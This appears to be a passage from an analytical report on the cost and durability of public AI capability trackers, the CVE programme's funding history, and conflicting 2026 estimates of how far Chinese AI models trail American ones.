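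| Yearly cost | Tasks of a working day | Tasks of a working week |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Running the models, at $20 or $100 a run | $0.4m | $2.0m |
| Paying people to do the tasks | $0.2m | $1.2m |
| Writing and checking tasks, at $5,000 or $25,000 each | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| Total | $6.1m | $10.7m |

The prices are guesses and could easily be off by a factor of two. The $5 million that METR wanted for its work on capabilities in 2026 suggests that the total for shorter tasks is about right, especially as developers give METR free tokens.

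More worryingly, every cost except staff grows with the length of the tasks. With tasks that take a person a month, the same arithmetic gives about $28 million a year, and if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will move from week-long to month-long tasks in about seven months. Falling computing prices would reduce one row of the table but wouldn't make people any faster at the tasks.

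So hosts will have to economise, and each way makes the record worse. They can use fewer tasks, which widens the margins of error, or rely more on experts' estimates of how long a task takes. They can let models use less computing power, although UK AISI found that this changes the measured ability. Or they can reuse other people's results, as Epoch does, which works only while somebody else is paying for the tests.

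Timing people is also becoming harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many software developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates measuring how long any one task takes. METR ran into this while studying how much AI speeds developers up, but anyone who needs human timings for software tasks will probably have the same problem.

Old tests need upkeep too. Epoch received $70,000 to improve FrontierMath in 2025, a small sum given how many errors were found a year later. Funders give less for maintenance than for launches, and developers are among the few who will pay for maintenance. Governments also accept developers' help. According to HM Treasury, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

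On these estimates, a tracker with week-long tasks would cost about 13 per cent of UK AISI's £60 million budget but 70 per cent of CAISI's $15 million. CAISI could keep a thorough public record only by giving up most of its other work.

### Trackers that stopped

Lack of money doesn't explain the best-known closures. Papers with Code was a free website that matched machine learning papers to their code and showed which method held the record on each benchmark. According to Coursera, co-creator Robert Stojnic once counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards on the site. Meta bought it in 2019 and shut it in July 2025. Meta said little about why, but it could have afforded to keep the site running. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that the address now redirects to a Hugging Face page and that the leaderboards are gone. Codesota hopes to replace the site, so it has a reason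 to stress the loss. The underlying data are still public.

Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. The leaderboard had run since 2023 and tested more than 13,000 open models on the same benchmarks. The team said the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that developers might keep improving their scores on tests that no longer mattered. That is a good reason to retire a benchmark, but a host with a duty to keep a record would have replaced the tests, as Hugging Face did in 2024.

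An older attempt depended on too few people. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, began collecting results from across AI research in a project called AI Progress Measurement. Peter Eckersley, who led the project, left the foundation the next year, and the project faded.

A rich owner is a poor guarantee that a tracker will last, because all three hosts ran theirs as a sideline and lost little by stopping. Epoch's main business is measurement, so it would be much slower to drop its index. Arena's is too, but Arena is a company and could be sold, like Papers with Code, which was independent until Meta bought it.

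Open data reduces the damage when a host closes. When Papers with Code closed, its licence let other people copy and reuse the old results. But an archived copy doesn't cover new models, and in this field a list with no new entries is out of date within months.

### The list of software flaws that nearly stopped

The closest parallel to a public record of AI capabilities may be the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. Since 1999 it has given each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that companies, governments and makers of security tools can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, runs the list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, unrelated to CAISI).

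In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE program was about to expire and that a break would harm national databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the website would stay up but that MITRE would add no new flaws after 16 April. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. CISA's *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* denied that there had been a funding shortage and blamed "a contract administration issue". If so, an administrative problem nearly stopped a list that the industry relied on, which is even less comforting than a shortage of money.

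The rescue took about a day because security software all over the world reads the list automatically, so a stoppage would have hurt many people. No comparable group depended on Papers with Code, and few people now depend on Epoch's index. A tracker's funding becomes more secure as banks, insurers or regulators build it into their routines, but any errors in it then do them more harm.

CISA and MITRE have since agreed on a new contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the programme seems to have moved into a protected part of CISA's budget. CVE board member Pete Allor says it previously competed for whatever money was left over. In January 2026, the board heard that funding would not run out that March.

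But the contract is secret. One person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". MITRE has refused to show it to a board member who asked repeatedly, and the board is only advisory, so MITRE has the last word. A host of AI results needs readers to believe that nobody is pressuring it, so secret terms would be a serious fault even if the funding were secure.

Meanwhile, some board members had set up a CVE Foundation to look for ways to depend less on one government. The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own system for identifying flaws, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply of new ones stopped. According to CSO Online, some Europeans dislike relying on a list that the US government pays for, and there has been talk of changing an EU law to refer to European identifiers. Rival lists do more harm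 here than rival AI trackers would, because CVE numbers are meant to let everyone use the same identifier for the same flaw.

Congress has not made the arrangement permanent. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal to use the yearly defence bill to put CISA in charge of the programme by law and require it to draw up a modernisation plan with NIST. The proposal was not on the list of amendments for a House vote, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Officials had also warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting. A law about AI testing would run the same risk if it named particular benchmarks, so it would do better to leave the choice of tests to the host.

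The programme's funding is secure, but its workload is still a problem. By mid-September 2026 it had published more than 67,000 new entries for the year, partly because AI now finds flaws so quickly, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. MITRE copes because other organisations do most of the work, and 453 of them could assign numbers by the time of CISA's statement. The quality of entries is uneven as a result. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes one expert's complaint that a "huge and growing percentage" of new entries don't identify the affected software in a machine-readable form. Another expert, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, said that many of the quality measures CISA proposes could be calculated today but that nobody publishes them.

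## Do different hosts reach different answers?

A tracker with secure funding can still be wrong. One check is whether hosts that do their own testing agree. Most of them have tried to estimate how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and the estimates published in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to eight months.

Most hosts define the lag roughly as the number of months between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the American model it performs most like. But they differ in which tasks and American models they choose, how much effort they put into testing, and what they count as a match. These choices explain most of the spread in their estimates.

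### CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a task. (In its announcement, CAISI rounds the scale so that the odds triple with every 200 points, which gives about 12.) On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

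The size of the gap varied a lot between the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Held out | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
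| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| Three school mathematics contests | Public | 96–100% | 96–97% |

Three benchmarks account for nearly all of the gap. Even on those, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only four or five times DeepSeek's. This is compatible with the estimate of 14 times, which is for a single task. Every benchmark includes some tasks that both models can solve and some that neither can, and these bring the two averages closer together.

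Each score had a margin of error of 28 points. If American models gained 460 points in the eight months after GPT-5, the American model that DeepSeek's most closely matched, that margin is only about two weeks of progress. Luck on the tasks therefore can't explain why DeepSeek's own figures put its model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale, which gives it three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task.

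A faulty set-up is also an unlikely explanation, because CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced its published score on GPQA-Diamond. The remaining explanation is the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek did badly on both held-out tests, as one would expect if training on public benchmarks had raised its other scores. But it was furthest behind on a public set of hacking puzzles, so such training can't fully explain the results. DeepSeek may have put less work into hacking than into the skills it advertises.

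CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, but its chart contrasting them with DeepSeek's shows only the CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek trails. The chart therefore exaggerates the contrast, though the eight-month estimate doesn't depend on it.

### Two institutes test GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In July CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

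The drop from eight months to six may come partly from CAISI's new list of benchmarks rather than from Chinese progress. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got almost the same scores on seven of the eight benchmarks that both took. GLM did clearly better only on the hacking puzzles, with 39 per cent against 32, and scored slightly lower on PortBench. But CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek had trailed most, and added ExploitBench to the hacking benchmarks. Choosing benchmarks in advance doesn't make one report comparable with the next if the list changes between them.

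Z.ai rated its own model much more favourably, placing GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than about two months old. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 and the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 in May.

CAISI did try to get good results from the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had written, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

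UK AISI tested the same model in the same month, but only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes many steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and by more than seven in the simulated attack.

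UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall halfway because it lacks the persistence for a long job rather than the hacking skill for the next step.

The institute gave each model five attempts at every short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. This limit could have distorted the comparison, but the institute matched the Chinese models with the same American ones as before when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

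UK AISI also says it "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it or build a better scaffold for it. The true lag in hacking may therefore be somewhat shorter than four to seven months.

CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's hacking ability separately from its overall ability, and also found it similar to that of Opus 4.6. This is the cleanest comparison available, since two governments tested the same model in the same domain, mostly with different tasks, and matched it to the same American model. It's still weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected institutes would be, because these two use the same testing software and sometimes run tests together.

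### Six weeks or five months for Kimi K3

The widest disagreement was over Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks".

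*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, estimates how far Kimi K3 lagged the US frontier on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 fell between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, for a lag of about six weeks. On Epoch AI's index, it fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

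The second figure is provisional. Epoch hadn't yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01 estimated a score of 155.5 from the first available results, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly 154 to 158. In Epoch's May data, GPT-5.2 scores about 154 and GPT-5.5 about 158, so Kimi K3 could have been three to seven months behind. Even three months is twice the lag on Artificial Analysis's index.

The indexes differ mainly in which skills they weight most. By scaling01's count, tasks for agents and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index, while Epoch's includes more hard mathematics. Kimi K3 was excellent at some kinds of programming and much weaker at research mathematics. The Decoder reports that it came first in Arena's ranking for website code, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. By Arena's formula, voters would prefer its work to Fable 5's about 57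 per cent of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it solved about 39 per cent of the problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent.

An earlier Moonshot model was just as uneven, so whether Moonshot had caught up with Claude Opus 4 depended on the test. In CAISI's tests in late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4, which was over five months older, by 18 points on a mathematics contest but trailed it by ten points at fixing software.

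Kimi K3 was also weak at hacking. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

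The size of that gap depends on which American models Kimi K3 is compared with. It scored 25 points below the 57 per cent that CAISI had reported for Claude Mythos Preview earlier in July, a smaller gap than the 44 points in the joint test. The American models in that test were probably newer, but they weren't named, so readers can't work out how many months behind Kimi K3 was. They can see, though, that it hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview, which was more than three months old.

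UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Scores also change a little when a tester repeats a benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24 per cent in the joint test.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at ordinary programming. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so any data Moonshot collected would contain few answers to them. This explanation is plausible, but CAISI found the reverse pattern for GLM-5.2, which lagged less in hacking (four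 months) than overall (six).

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also caught up in hacking fairly quickly. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The institute concludes that the gap, about four months in this case, has "broadly held" since July.

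Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If so, the score describes the model Moonshot chose to release, and the company could probably have built one that was better at hacking. Trackers will face this problem more often if other developers do the same, because a low score will no longer show what a country's developers can do.

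### From points to months

Hosts that agree on two models' scores can still disagree about how far one lags the other, because they have to convert a difference in points into a length of time. Epoch AI has published two estimates from its own index that look inconsistent. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The two comparisons are almost the same, because nearly all of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

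The periods differ, and so do the rules for deciding when a model has caught up. For the seven-month figure, Epoch treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. For the four-month figure, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of its benchmark results and treated the open-weight model as equal if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

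The second rule favors the model that is behind. New models often have few benchmark results, which makes their scores uncertain, and the more uncertain a model's score is, the more often that model will beat a stronger one by luck. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

There is a simpler way to do the conversion. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year:

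8 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.57 years ≈ 7 months

One set of scores gives a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the rule. The longest of these is close to CAISI's eight months. Epoch AI adds that its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because American companies don't release all their best models.

Some published comparisons can't be converted into a lag in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, and described the gap as largely closed. But a small difference in scores can hide a long lag if the test is too easy. On CAISI's three mathematics contests, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by three points or less.

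The lag also grows between releases. If a Chinese model matches a four-month-old American one on the day it comes out, and no better Chinese model appears for two months, the lag grows to six months. CAISI and UK AISI measure from the American model's release to the matching Chinese model's release, when that model's lag is shortest. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including those between releases.

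All these estimates look backwards, but people who protect computer networks also need to know when anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index in March 2027, 11 months after its release. That gap is much longer than the five-month lag because Mythos Preview was such a large advance. The forecast had a range of late December 2026 to June 2027 and assumed that recent trends would continue.

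Hosts disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI found that it narrowed in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's estimate for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months to four. *On Kimi K3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, notes that Kimi K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. A headline about China catching up may therefore be right about hacking or website code but wrong about general ability.

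### Do the answers follow the hosts' interests?

| Who measured | Chinese model | What they measured | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
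| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| scaling01, from Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | Mostly agent tasks and programming | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.5 months |
| scaling01, from Epoch's method | Kimi K3 | General ability | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated attacks | Mythos 5 | 4 months |

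The clearest sign of self-interest is in the developers' own figures. DeepSeek and Z.ai both put their models much closer to the American frontier than CAISI did. They chose benchmarks that suited their models, but probably didn't invent scores, since CAISI could reproduce the published ones it checked. Moonshot was more balanced, reporting that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks it listed, but scaling01 notes that the list had no tests of hacking, biology or long documents.

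CAISI's parent department would like the gap to be large. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's estimate of eight months is also the longest lag in the table. But it covers more domains than UK AISI's tests, and Epoch, which has no such parent department, has a general index that gives a lag of about seven months when the gap is divided by the trend.

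UK AISI may have the opposite incentive, because a security institute gets more attention when dangerous abilities are about to spread. But the two institutes got the same result the one time they measured the same thing. Any bias in CAISI's scores is too small to distinguish from the effects of domain, date and method. Political slant is much easier to find in officials' statements about the scores.

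The institutes differ much more on price, where CAISI's choice of comparison model favoured American companies. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini and found DeepSeek between 53 per cent cheaper and 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Opus cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek at $0.28.

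Both comparisons are defensible. CAISI wanted an American model of similar ability but excluded any that cost much more per token than DeepSeek, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That rule makes sense for a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, but it guarantees that the prices will be fairly close. A reader who saw only CAISI's figures would not learn how much cheaper DeepSeek was than an American flagship model it could match on some tasks.

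### Tests that only governments can run

Chinese developers could fairly complain that only the US government can run some of the tests where American models have their largest leads. PortBench belongs to CAISI, and nobody outside it can check the tasks or scoring. For the hacking tests, CAISI and UK AISI ran American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. Moonshot could rerun the public ExploitBench on its own model, but it couldn't reproduce the American scores.

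There are good reasons for both practices, which keep test tasks out of training data and stop refusals from hiding a model's ability. American models also lead on other hosts' tests. DeepSeek trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, whose hidden tasks belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, and by 39 on a public set of hacking puzzles. Kimi K3 trailed badly on FrontierMath, which Epoch runs. Dropping PortBench would change the estimated lag, but American models would still be ahead.

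CAISI could still do more to answer the complaint by letting another institute run PortBench and publishing that institute's scores beside its own. In May it promised a detailed description of the benchmark, but its July report included only a short paragraph on it.

It could also publish hacking scores for the American models as customers get them, with safeguards on. Testing with the safeguards off shows what American companies can build, which is the right measure for comparing two countries' technology. But criminals normally can't use those versions, while they can download GLM-5.2, which never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks. The gap that matters to a power company worried about attacks is the one between the models criminals can use, and it may be much smaller than four months.
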